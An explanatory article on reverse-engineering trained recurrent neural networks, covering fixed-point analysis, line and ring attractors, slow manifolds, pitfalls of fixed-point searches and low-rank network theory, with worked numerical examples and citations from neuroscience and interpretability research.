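# Reverse-engineering recurrent neural network dynamics and the evidence behind its claims

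## What reverse-engineering a recurrent network means

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Engineers use RNNs where order and timing matter, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections until its outputs match the desired ones. Reverse-engineering means finding out how the trained network produces those outputs, which training does not explain. *Reverse engineering trained networks*, a Technion laboratory's short introduction to its research, compares the problem to one in biology, where one can roughly understand the laws of evolution and still not understand a particular organism.

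### The state as a moving point

A single equation covers what happens inside the network from one step to the next:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, and h(t) is the hidden state, the list of all the units' activities at that step. F is the update rule, which training shapes. In the simplest design, F multiplies the old state by a matrix of recurrent weights (one number for each connection between units), adds the input multiplied by a matrix of input weights, and passes each result through a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. A separate map, y(t) = G(h(t)), computes the output from the state, often as a weighted sum. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) defines a state as the variables that, together with the present input, determine the future without the past. So h(t) contains everything the network retains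 of earlier inputs. Many papers write the same model in continuous time, giving the state's rate of change instead of its next value, and the ideas below carry over.

A list of N numbers is also a point in a space with N axes, one per unit. Each update moves the point, and a whole run of the network traces a path. If the input stays constant, F gives every point an arrow showing the direction and speed of the next move. Together, these arrows make up the population flow. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a pendulum, whose state is two numbers, position and velocity. A plot of the arrows shows how the pendulum will move from any starting state. Pushing the pendulum with a finger moves the state off its path, and the state then follows the arrows from the new point. An input to a neural circuit can act like that push.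 It can also stay on and change the arrows, so that the same circuit performs different computations in different contexts.

A state where the arrow has zero length is a fixed point, meaning the update leaves it unchanged. A fixed point is an attractor if nearby states move towards it, and a saddle if they approach along some directions and leave along others. A line of fixed points, or of slow points (states that the update changes only slightly), can also draw in nearby states. The state's position along such a line, called a line attractor, can store a continuous quantity such as a running total.

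A single unit with the update rule h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)) shows this. Without input, it has three fixed points: attractors at about −0.96 and +0.96, and an unstable point at 0. If the state starts at −0.96, a one-step pulse of +3 moves it to about 0.80. It then climbs through 0.92 and 0.95 and settles at 0.96, so the unit has stored one bit. A pulse of +1 moves the state only to −0.72, which is still negative, so it returns to −0.96.

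### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone can work out the mechanism of a one-unit network from its weights by hand. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), whose method of locating fixed points became a common starting point in the field, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units, which has a million entries in its recurrent weight matrix. Every entry can be inspected, but reading them doesn't show how the network remembers anything.

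Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge sits in millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and compute every intermediate activity, so in a sense they have a complete description. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know of no one who feels they understand how the processing works.

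*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to a system whose workings are already known, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. The wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors was complete, and accurate enough to run Donkey Kong in simulation. The analyses found real structure but missed what an electrical engineering student learns about the chip: registers that hold numbers, adders that combine them, and a cycle that fetches one instruction after another.

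The student's description is shorter than the wiring diagram. Lillicrap and Kording use the example of tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, though a player who follows three rules will never lose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this idea precise by treating structure as compressibility, so that a system has structure if one can state the process behind it in fewer bits than the observations take. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes scoring explanations by their complexity and their faithfulness to the model. It concedes that the usual measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a human reader, who may not understand even a short formula.

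A short description is also of little use if it predicts nothing new. "Two attractors with a boundary at zero" is a useful account of the one-unit memory because it yields predictions that were not built into it. A single pulse weaker than about 1.9 should leave no lasting trace on a unit at rest at −0.96, and any stronger one should flip it. Reducing the self-connection from 2 to below 1 should eliminate both attractors, and the memory with them. An explanation goes beyond a summary of past runs by predicting what will happen under new conditions and under interventions, which are deliberate changes to activity, weights or input.

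Such descriptions may not always exist. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that they do for networks with anything like human breadth, because most of what such a network stores comes from the world, and much of the world consists of particulars that no short rule captures. No short set of rules for playing Go well is known, and networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did not readily compress below about 100,000 parameters at the time. Lillicrap and Kording would rather study the architecture, objective and learning rule, which can be described briefly. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes the same approach but suggests that more compact accounts of the trained networks remain to be found.

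How much this objection matters depends on the task. Most of the networks in this literature perform small tasks, like holding a few bits or averaging two pulses, and Sussillo and Barak say they kept their tasks simple. Lillicrap and Kording expect good models where the world is simple, as with the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns. So a short account of a three-bit memory does not refute them, and it is weak evidence that a network trained on a whole language also has a short account.

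### Levels of description

A recurrent network can be described at different levels. For example, Sussillo and Barak trained a network to act as a three-bit memory. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs has to hold the sign of the last pulse from its matching input. Below is one claim about that network at each of five levels. The last claim is invented to show what a claim at that level looks like.

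| Level | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Each output keeps the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignores the other two inputs. |
| Population flow | Eight attractors, one for each combination of three bits, hold the memories. |
| Local dynamics | Close to certain saddles, the state escapes along one direction and returns along the other 999. |
| Connectivity | Training changed the effective recurrent weights by a matrix that three pairs of vectors can generate. |
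| Single neurons | Unit 12 is active only while the second bit is +1. |

This scheme divides an older one more finely. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI researchers use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representation it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. For a cash register, the problem is addition, the algorithm is carrying digits in decimal, and the parts are gears or silicon. Behaviour corresponds to the problem. Flow and local dynamics belong roughly to the algorithm, and weights and neurons to the parts.

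A network's weight matrix completely determines its flow, but many different matrices can produce eight attractors, so a finding about the flow constrains the wiring without determining it. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, review evidence that many neurons in higher brain areas respond to mixtures of task variables, and that the mixture can change in the middle of a trial. Separate signals in the population therefore need not mean separate classes of cell. Bayones and colleagues treat the single-neuron and population descriptions as complementary. He and colleagues ask only that each study state the level of its main claim, since covering every level at once may not be feasible.

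Work on RNNs long focused on how the joint activity of a network's units changes over time. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes more recent efforts to extend the analysis to the connections between units, helped by low-rank networks, whose recurrent weights are built from a few pairs of vectors.

### Five strengths of claim

Two researchers can agree on the level and still make very different claims. "There is a line attractor" might mean that a line attractor matches the recorded activity, or that the network could not do its task without one. The weakest claim is that *the description fits*, meaning that a simpler account reproduces the activity or the output. Checking the fit rules out bad accounts but can leave several good ones. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations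 of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys that had to use one sensory input and ignore another, depending on context. Two mechanisms fit equally well, one in which the recurrent dynamics changed with context and one in which the inputs changed slightly, so fit alone could not distinguish them.

*The part is necessary* means that the behaviour fails without it. This is a causal claim, but it is uninformative on its own. Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one by one. Removing any of 1,565 had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games they tried. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that the game happens to depend on, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

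*The part is sufficient* if it can do the job without the rest of the network. Jonas and Kording mention a demanding version, in which one describes a region's inputs, transformation and outputs so precisely that a synthetic component could replace the region. Sussillo and Barak tried something similar when they ran a succession of simple linear systems in place of a trained network and compared the results. Vyas and colleagues use the word more loosely when they call a 2015 experiment a "sufficiency test". In that experiment, David Sussillo and others trained RNNs to turn simple preparatory signals into patterns of muscle activity, and the networks optimised to be simple arrived at a low-dimensional oscillator. This shows that rotating activity *can* generate such patterns, but only recordings and interventions in the cortex can determine whether motor cortex generates them that way.

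A claim that *the mechanism is general* applies to networks other than the one studied, with different starting weights, architectures or tasks. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) cites such a claim from earlier work on text classifiers, that RNNs trained to sort text into N categories form attractors in the shape of a simplex with N−1 dimensions, which is a line for two categories and a triangle for three. Studying only one network cannot support a claim like this. Networks may also share a flow but differ in every weight, so a mechanism can be general at one level and not at another.

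The strongest claim is that the explanation is complete, meaning it accounts for everything in how the network performs the task. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that an explanation would count as complete if its descriptive language were good enough for an engineer to write the network down directly, without training. The 6502 microprocessor meets this standard because engineers did write it down. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* still calls full understanding of RNN dynamics and mechanisms an open problem.

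A claim can reach one of these strengths without meeting the requirements of those below it. A part can be necessary but far from sufficient, as a power cable is for a computer. A description can fit a hundred networks even if no one has intervened in any of them.

### Where the programme came from, and who wants it

*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) traces the use of artificial networks in neuroscience to work by Zipser and Andersen in 1988. Modellers also built networks by hand to implement a mechanism they already had in mind, as John Hopfield did in 1982 for associative memory, so they had little need to ask how the network worked. Training recurrent networks was very difficult until better algorithms made it easier around 2010. Researchers then had networks that performed tasks using mechanisms nobody had chosen. *Opening the Black Box* was a response to that situation.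 In the same year, Valerio Mante and colleagues compared a trained network with recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex.

Neuroscientists use a trained network as a stand-in for a real neural circuit, which Vyas and colleagues describe as hard to sample, hard to run under novel conditions, and governed by equations nobody knows exactly. An RNN runs quickly, accepts any input and has known equations. Researchers can train it on the animal's task or fit it to the animal's recordings, work out its mechanism, and treat that mechanism as a hypothesis to test in the laboratory. Vyas and colleagues point out that the oscillator result could in principle have predicted the rotating activity in motor cortex before it was reported in 2012. In 2026, Bayones and colleagues still described RNNs as testbeds for generating and evaluating hypotheses.

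Interpretability researchers, who try to explain learned systems by their internal workings, want to understand the network itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides their version of reverse-engineering into three steps: splitting the network into components, describing what each one does, and validating the descriptions. According to He and colleagues, the hope is to predict a network's behaviour across a wide range of scenarios, including those in which it goes wrong.

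The two groups can study the same network but need different things from it. A neuroscientist can accept a rough account of the RNN if it leads to a precise prediction about neurons, but has to drop the hypothesis if the animal's brain turns out to work differently. Someone who plans to rely on the network gains nothing from checking the account against a brain, and a rough account may leave out behaviour that matters.

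## Evidence from the flow of the population state

The population flow describes how every hidden state changes, but nobody can draw the full flow of a network with 1,000 units. Researchers usually look instead for fixed points, the few states where the flow is zero. Close to a fixed point, a nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear system, which is easy to solve. If the network's computation happens near such points, a handful of linear systems may be enough to explain it. Sussillo and Barak proposed this as a hypothesis, and most of the evidence at this level depends on it.

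### Finding the fixed points

Running a network forward until it settles will find its attractors. Running it backwards will find its repellers, the points that nearby states leave in every direction. Neither finds saddles, which often sit on the boundary between two memories. Sussillo and Barak therefore turned the search into a minimisation problem. For a constant input x, let

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

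The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so q is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step. It is zero at fixed points and nowhere else. The analyst runs the trained network on its task, picks some of the states it visits, and starts a standard optimiser from each one. The optimiser leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts h until q stops falling. Many runs end at the same point, so the analyst discards the duplicates. This leaves a list of fixed points and any slow points, where q is small but not zero.

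A single unit with the rule h(t+1) = tanh(1.5h(t)) shows how searching for fixed points differs from running the network. It is the memory unit from the opening section with a weaker self-connection and no input. Its fixed points, the solutions of h = tanh(1.5h), are 0 and about ±0.859. If the unit starts at 0.3, its state rises through 0.42, 0.56 and 0.69 towards 0.859. A search that descends q from 0.3 ends instead at 0, a fixed point that the running unit moves away from, because q has a local peak at about 0.44 and slopes down on either side.

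The next step is to compute the Jacobian at each fixed point. For one unit, this is the derivative of the update rule, which at a fixed point equals 1.5(1 − h²). At 0 the derivative is 1.5, so a small deviation grows by half at every step and the point is unstable. At ±0.859 it is about 0.39, so a small deviation shrinks to about 39% of its size at every step and the point is stable. Any positive state ends up at +0.859 and any negative one at −0.859, so the unit stores one bit.

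With N units, the Jacobian J is an N × N matrix, and a small deviation δ from the fixed point follows δ(t+1) ≈ Jδ(t). An eigenvector of J is a direction that J only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. Together they make up a mode. A deviation along a mode fades if the magnitude of λ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation. The time constant,

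τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

is the number of steps in which a deviation shrinks or grows by a factor of about 2.72. An eigenvalue of 0.39 gives a time constant of about one step. For 0.99 the logarithm is about −0.01005, so the time constant is about 100 steps, and for 0.999 it is about 1,000. Small errors in an eigenvalue close to 1 therefore make a large difference to how long the network seems to remember.

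### Which inputs a mode retains

The time constant gives the lifetime of a deviation but doesn't tell us which inputs cause one. For that we need two kinds of eigenvector. The ordinary or right eigenvector r is the direction in which the mode holds its deviation. The left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓJ = λℓ, and it measures how much of any push ends up in the mode. A small input x pushes the state by J_in x, where J_in is the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the input. After k further steps, the mode's share of that push is

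λᵏ r (ℓ · J_in x)

where ℓ has been scaled to make ℓ · r = 1.

A network of two units shows how r and ℓ can differ. Suppose that at each step unit 1 adds unit 2's value to its own, while unit 2 halves. The mode with eigenvalue 1 has right eigenvector r = (1, 0), so the lasting memory is entirely in unit 1. Its left eigenvector is ℓ = (1, 2). A push of 1 on unit 2 alone leaves a permanent 2 in unit 1, because unit 1 accumulates 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on. A push of 2 on unit 1 and −1 on unit 2 decays to zero, since ℓ · (2, −1) = 0. In both cases, the initial effect on unit 1 is a poor guide to what the network retains.

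### Three test networks

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on three trained networks. All three ran in continuous time, where a small deviation from a fixed point decays along an eigenvector if the eigenvalue's real part is below 0 and grows if it is above 0. In discrete time, the threshold is a magnitude of 1.

The largest was the three-bit memory described earlier. Sussillo and Barak ran it through every switch of a single bit and took 600 states from those runs as starting points for the search. The search found 26 fixed points: the eight attractors that hold the memories, 16 saddles with one unstable direction each, and two points with four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check whether the network uses the saddles, they increased the size of one input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the new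 memory. Some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them, which does not happen in networks designed by hand to store eight patterns.

The second network had 200 units and had to output a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies its constant input specified. With each input held constant, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the state's orbit. The linearisation there has two unstable directions that together describe a rotation. The speed of this rotation agreed closely with the target frequency in all 51 cases, even though the state circles at a distance from any fixed point. The linear system does not explain the height of the wave, because its state would spiral outwards forever. The network's nonlinearity must therefore hold the orbit at a fixed size.

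The remaining network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, which had values between −1 and 1. This requires storing two numbers, and the search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. At each point, two eigenvalues were near zero and the other 98 modes decayed fast. States drifted slowly across the sheet. Sussillo and Barak ran 1,000-second simulations to map the drift, while a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds.

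They then tested the linear account by replacing the network with linear systems, except during the second in which each pulse arrived, when they ran the full network. At each moment after that, they applied the linear system for the nearest of 2,000 slow points. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous pulse into second place, or typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27. The replacement therefore stores new values well but shifts old ones only roughly. The test supports the account of how the network settles after a pulse, but not an account of how it responds during the pulse.

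### A line attractor for sentiment

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, extended the method from these small tasks to real text. They trained networks to read a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative. They used the simple or "vanilla" RNN and three gated architectures (LSTM, GRU and UGRNN), which have extra components that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The datasets were 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

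Maheswaranathan and colleagues illustrate their findings with an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Its individual units seem hard to interpret, but two or three directions account for about 90% of the variation in its state. They found about 500 approximate fixed points lying along a curve. When the input stopped, the state came almost to rest within a few steps. At each fixed point, the slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of around 100. After about 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review, about 84% of a deviation along the slowest mode remains, compared with about 17% along each of the next two.

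"Amazing" and "great" push the state towards one end of this curve, "bad" and "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words barely move it. The left eigenvector of the slowest mode gives positive and negative words large values of opposite sign, and neutral words values near zero. The right eigenvector points along the curve, which lines up with the weights that produce the verdict. So the network stores a running total of good and bad words as its position on the line attractor. The same arrangement appeared across architectures and datasets, with some exceptions, such as a vanilla network with an unstable oscillation.

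If this is how the networks work, they shouldn't do much better than a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a score for each word and ignores the order. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report the accuracy of both (in per cent):

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| UGRNN | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
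| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

The bag of words beats all four networks on IMDB, which fits the running-total account well. But the gated networks do better than the bag of words on Yelp, where the GRU makes over a third fewer errors, and a running total can't explain that. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that an additional mechanism handles phrases like "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo pursued the question in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020).

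Starting from the true state at each step, the linear system at the nearest fixed point predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10% of that state's length. This figure needs to be compared with the error from predicting no change, which would also be small if the state moves only a little at each step. Over many steps the errors add up and the two paths diverge, and the linearised network classifies reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM, so linear dynamics can do most of the task, even though the linear systems extracted from this LSTM can't replace it.

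### When linearisation is not enough

*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) justifies linearisation by the Hartman–Grobman theorem, under which the flow near a hyperbolic fixed point has the same qualitative form as its linearisation. A fixed point is hyperbolic if none of its eigenvalues has a magnitude of exactly 1 (or, in continuous time, a real part of exactly 0). No point on an exact line attractor meets this condition. Moving the state along the line brings it to another fixed point, so the eigenvalue in that direction is exactly 1. The theorem therefore does not cover the mode that holds the memory.

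The linearisation at a fixed point does not always determine how nearby states move. The rules h(t+1) = h, h(t+1) = h − h³ and h(t+1) = h + h³ all have a fixed point at 0 with a derivative of exactly 1, so their linearisations there are identical. But any value stays constant under the first rule, while small nonzero values drift back to 0 under the second and away from it under the third.

Although no trained network has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, the theorem doesn't specify how far from the fixed point the linear approximation holds. For example, the rule h(t+1) = 0.999h(t) + h(t)³ has a hyperbolic fixed point at 0, and linearisation correctly predicts slow decay near it, but beyond about ±0.032 the state grows in magnitude. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say it hasn't seemed to matter much in practice.

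*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks with different fixed points can have similar flow. Almost any change to a network's weights destroys a continuous attractor (a line, ring or sheet of fixed points). In the paper's simplest example, two units inhibit each other and the network has a line of fixed points. A small change to the weights leaves either one stable point or two stable points with a saddle between them. Judged by fixed points alone, these would be three different mechanisms. But after either change, the state still falls quickly onto a curve very close to the original line and then moves slowly along it.

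A theorem by Fenichel explains why. If the state returns to the line much faster than it moves along it, a condition called normal hyperbolicity, then any small enough change to the dynamics leaves an attracting curve of the same shape close to the old one. States on this curve, called a slow manifold, stay on it but may drift along it. Ságodi and colleagues also bound how far stored memories drift. Averaged over the manifold, a stored state moves no further in time t than t times the fastest drift speed anywhere on the manifold.

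This replaces a yes-or-no question about fixed points with a measurement of speed. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) applies this measurement to networks in which the combined activity of the units scales down each unit's response. The highest drift speed was between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At a speed of 10⁻³, the bound limits the average drift over 100 units of time to 0.1.

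Ságodi and colleagues trained vanilla, LSTM and GRU networks to remember an angle, ten of each design and size. Most had a slow ring with alternating stable points and saddles on it, and the number of points varied between networks. A few had slow cycles instead. Over the 256-step trials used in training, the drift speed bounded the memory error as predicted. Over much longer times, the state slides to the nearest stable point, so networks that perform equally well in training can end up with very different errors. The claim that a network has a ring attractor therefore applies to a particular time span.

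The older results hold up fairly well under this theory. When Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the weights of their averaging network, the sheet of slow points stayed in roughly the same place, the drift got faster, and the average error remained below 0.01. The sentiment networks are a less clear case, because the theory requires a clear gap between the speed along the manifold and the speed towards it. The slowest mode of the Yelp LSTM lasts ten times as long as the next two, but those two still last more than half the length of an average review. A thin band of slow states may describe that network better than a line.

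The three cubic rules show that eigenvalues alone cannot settle such cases. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) uses two kinds of evidence to support its report of a two-dimensional attractor in networks trained on many classifications at once. Every fixed point had two eigenvalues near zero (for the change in state per step), and the fixed points covered the whole sheet on which the network's state moved during trials. A network trained without input noise had no such sheet, so the finding depends on the training conditions as well as the task. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) connects such attractors to centre manifold theory, which deals with directions in which linearisation cannot determine stability.

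### What a search can miss

A search from many starting points can show that a fixed point exists but can't rule out others. In the one-unit example, a search that started only from states above 0.44 would miss the unstable point at 0. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) compared another approximate method, for networks whose units have piecewise-linear responses, with an exact method available for low-rank networks of this type. The exact method found all 17 fixed points of a network. Given the same amount of computation, the approximate method generally did not. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* describes another approach that aims to solve the fixed-point equations globally. *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth, 2025) starts from the observation that even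 the location of the fixed points is unknown in large chaotic networks.

The number of starting points varies widely. The 2020 sentiment study used 10,000 visited states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six for each rhythm, namely the average activity and five slightly altered copies of it. Six may be enough to find a point in the middle of a known orbit, but they provide little evidence about the rest of the space.

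Searching more widely can turn up irrelevant fixed points. In *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, Pollock (2020) warns that it is very easy to find fixed points far from any state the network visits during its task, which have nothing to do with the computation. He advises starting with a hypothesis about which fixed points would produce the behaviour. The search also misses limit cycles, closed loops on which a state can circulate forever, because the state never slows down there.

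The flow also depends on the input, and is different for each constant input. Suppose the one-unit memory receives a constant input of 0.22, so that h(t+1) = tanh(1.5h(t) + 0.22). The negative attractor and the unstable point both disappear, leaving one fixed point at about 0.92. But a state that starts at −0.859 takes 32 steps to become positive, because it passes a slow point near −0.59, where it moves only 0.008 per step. The unit would therefore still appear to store a negative value in a 20-step trial, but not in a 100-step trial.

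Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero for the memory and averaging networks, whose input pulses are brief, and held it at its actual value for the sine-wave network, whose fixed points did not exist without it. The choice is harder for text because a new word arrives at every step. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used zero, then repeated the linearisation with the average word as input and got the same results, but the average word was almost identical to zero, which weakens this check. For networks with noise, *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) searches for fixed points both with and without the shifts that noise causes, and some noise-driven networks behave in ways that linearisation at a fixed point doesn't explain.

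Whether a point counts as fixed also depends on the tolerance, the value below which q must fall. The slow point near −0.59 has a q of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so it would count as fixed under the tolerance of 10⁻⁴ that Sussillo and Barak used for their sheet, but not under 10⁻⁸, the default in the canns software package. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023) accepted q values up to 7 × 10⁻³ and merged points less than a distance of 1 apart, though it notes that the rejected points had much larger q values.

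Even the same cut-off can allow different amounts of movement, depending on how the squared distance is scaled. The 2019 sentiment study divided it by the number of units instead of by two. For a network of 100 units, a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ then allows a movement of 0.001 per step, about seven times as much as with the factor of ½. Tolerance is more useful when reported as the distance a state could drift during one trial. Repeating the analysis with several cut-offs also helps. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did this and found similar results.

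Most papers plot fixed points using principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which the states vary most and discards the rest. A spiral seen along its axis looks like a closed ring, and two distant states can land on the same spot. The discarded directions can also matter to the task. In the three-bit memory, the input pulses lay outside the three main directions, so Sussillo and Barak had to include the input direction in their plot to show the state passing the saddle. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked their curve by fitting a one-dimensional coordinate to the fixed points in the full space, and this coordinate matched position along the plotted curve. The projection also doesn't affect eigenvalues computed from the full Jacobian.

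### Which fixed point to use

After finding the fixed points, the analyst must match each state with one of them. Analysts usually choose the nearest, but it isn't always the best. In the one-unit memory without input, the state 0.45 is nearer to 0.859 than to 0. Linearising around 0.859 predicts a next state of about 0.70, and linearising around 0 predicts about 0.68. The true value is 0.59, so the more distant point gives the better prediction.

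Smith and colleagues let training make the choice. Their Jacobian switching linear dynamical system has its own state, a(t), and trains alongside an ordinary RNN. At each step, a small additional network, called the expansion network, takes the previous state a(t−1) and outputs a point e. The system then applies the RNN's own linearisation around that point:

a(t) = e + J(e)(a(t−1) − e) + J_in(e)(x(t) − x*)

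where x* is the constant input chosen for the linearisation. Training pursues four goals at once. Both systems must perform the task, e must be close to a fixed point of the RNN, and a(t) must stay close to the RNN's state. After training, every state has a definite expansion point, and there's no need for a separate search.

Smith and colleagues compared the switching system with the standard method on a version of the three-bit memory task and on a task where the network had to add up one of two inputs and ignore the other. They trained ten networks for each method. The standard method's linear systems diverged unless the true state replaced the predicted one at every step. The switching system ran for whole 25-step trials without this replacement and still had a much smaller error.

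Part of this improvement came from changing the network. An ordinary GRU trained on the three-bit task had stable points at the eight corners of a cube and saddles between them, much like the network from 2013. The jointly trained GRU had eight points with two or three eigenvalues very close to 1, and slow points in place of the saddles. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of the trained ordinary GRU, its saddles disappeared too. But on the adding task, the two kinds of training led to basically the same solution.

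So the method identifies which point to use for a network trained with it. Anyone who wants to explain an existing network has to check that joint training hasn't replaced its original mechanism. Someone free to choose the network may welcome the change, since linear systems describe the resulting network better.

Smith and colleagues also built the method into a model of recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements, and the result was surprisingly simple. The expansion points varied slightly, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so a single linear system generated all the model's movement dynamics. They also suggest using the method to look for the limits of fixed-point analysis, because they expect the method to fail only where switching between linearisations describes the dynamics badly. Any failure would still need checking,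 since training can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a poor balance between the four goals.

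## Evidence from the weights and from reduced models

Fixed points describe how a network's state behaves, but not how its connections produce that behaviour. In most trained networks, the weight matrix is too complicated to reveal this directly. Low-rank networks are an exception because their dynamics can be derived from their weights in a few lines of algebra. Researchers study them for this reason, and also use them as simplified models of networks whose weights lack this structure.

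### From a weight matrix to one equation

Take a network of N units in continuous time. Unit i has an activation xᵢ and sends φ(xᵢ) to the other units, where φ is a squashing function such as tanh. It also receives an outside input u through a weight Iᵢ:

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + Iᵢ u

Here τ is the time constant with which a unit's activation decays if nothing drives it. Now suppose that the recurrent matrix J has rank one, so that a single pair of vectors generates it: Jᵢⱼ = mᵢ nⱼ / N. The recurrent input to unit i is then

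mᵢ × (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(xⱼ)

The sum is the same for every unit, so the whole network shares one signal. The value nⱼ sets how much unit j contributes to that signal, and mᵢ sets how strongly unit i responds to it.

Recurrent input can therefore push the state only along m, and outside input can push it only along I. Anything else in the state decays, with less than 1% left after a time of 5τ. What remains has the form xᵢ = κmᵢ + Iᵢv, where v is a smoothed copy of the input that settles at u if the input stays constant. Substituting this into the equation for xᵢ and collecting the terms that contain mᵢ gives

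τ dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(κmⱼ + Iⱼu)

The N equations have been reduced to one, whose only variable, κ, is the network's position along m. Everything else in the equation is a weight or an input. A network of rank R has R variables like κ.

In the simplest case every mᵢ is 1, every nⱼ is 1.5, φ is tanh and there is no input, so τ dκ/dt = −κ + 1.5 tanh κ. The fixed points, where κ = 1.5 tanh κ, are 0 and about ±1.29. The slope of the right-hand side is +0.5 at 0, so that point is unstable, and about −0.61 at ±1.29, so those points are stable. This is the earlier one-unit memory spread over a population. At ±1.29 every unit's output is ±0.859, the value the single unit stored.

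The equation also predicts the effect of silencing units. Silencing a fraction f of them changes the 1.5 to 1.5(1 − f). Silencing a fifth should move the two memories inward to about ±0.79, and silencing more than a third should eliminate both.

A small change to this network shows how little we can infer about the wiring from the flow. If every mᵢ stays at 1 but nⱼ is 3 in half the units and 0 in the other half, the average is still 1.5, so the equation for κ is the same. As long as the state lies along m, every unit behaves as before, and we could not distinguish the split network from the uniform one by recording from them. We could distinguish them by silencing units, because losing any half of the uniform network destroys the memory, while the split network can lose the half with nⱼ = 0 without any effect on the memory.

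### Classes of neurons

Neurons with different weights can also create flows that a uniform population cannot. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) treat each neuron's entries in m, n and I as random draws from a Gaussian distribution. Neurons that share a distribution form a population. They show that a large network with one population, whose weights average zero, has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank.

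This follows from the overlaps between the m and n vectors, which form an R × R matrix. Each distinct real eigenvalue of that matrix above 1 creates a pair of fixed points. The pair for the largest eigenvalue is stable, and the others are saddles. Complex eigenvalues can produce a cycle. If eigenvalues are equal, the theory predicts a continuous attractor, such as a ring. In a network of finite size, random variation in the sampled weights makes these eigenvalues unequal and leaves a slow manifold with a few fixed points on it, much like those Ságodi and colleagues found in trained networks.

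With two populations, even a rank-one network can have three stable points. Beiran and colleagues' recipe gives the populations feedback of opposite sign and makes one of them saturate sooner. A simplified version has half its units with m = 5 and n = −1 (call them steep) and half with m = 1 and n = 6 (shallow):

τ dκ/dt = −κ + ½[6 tanh κ − tanh(5κ)]

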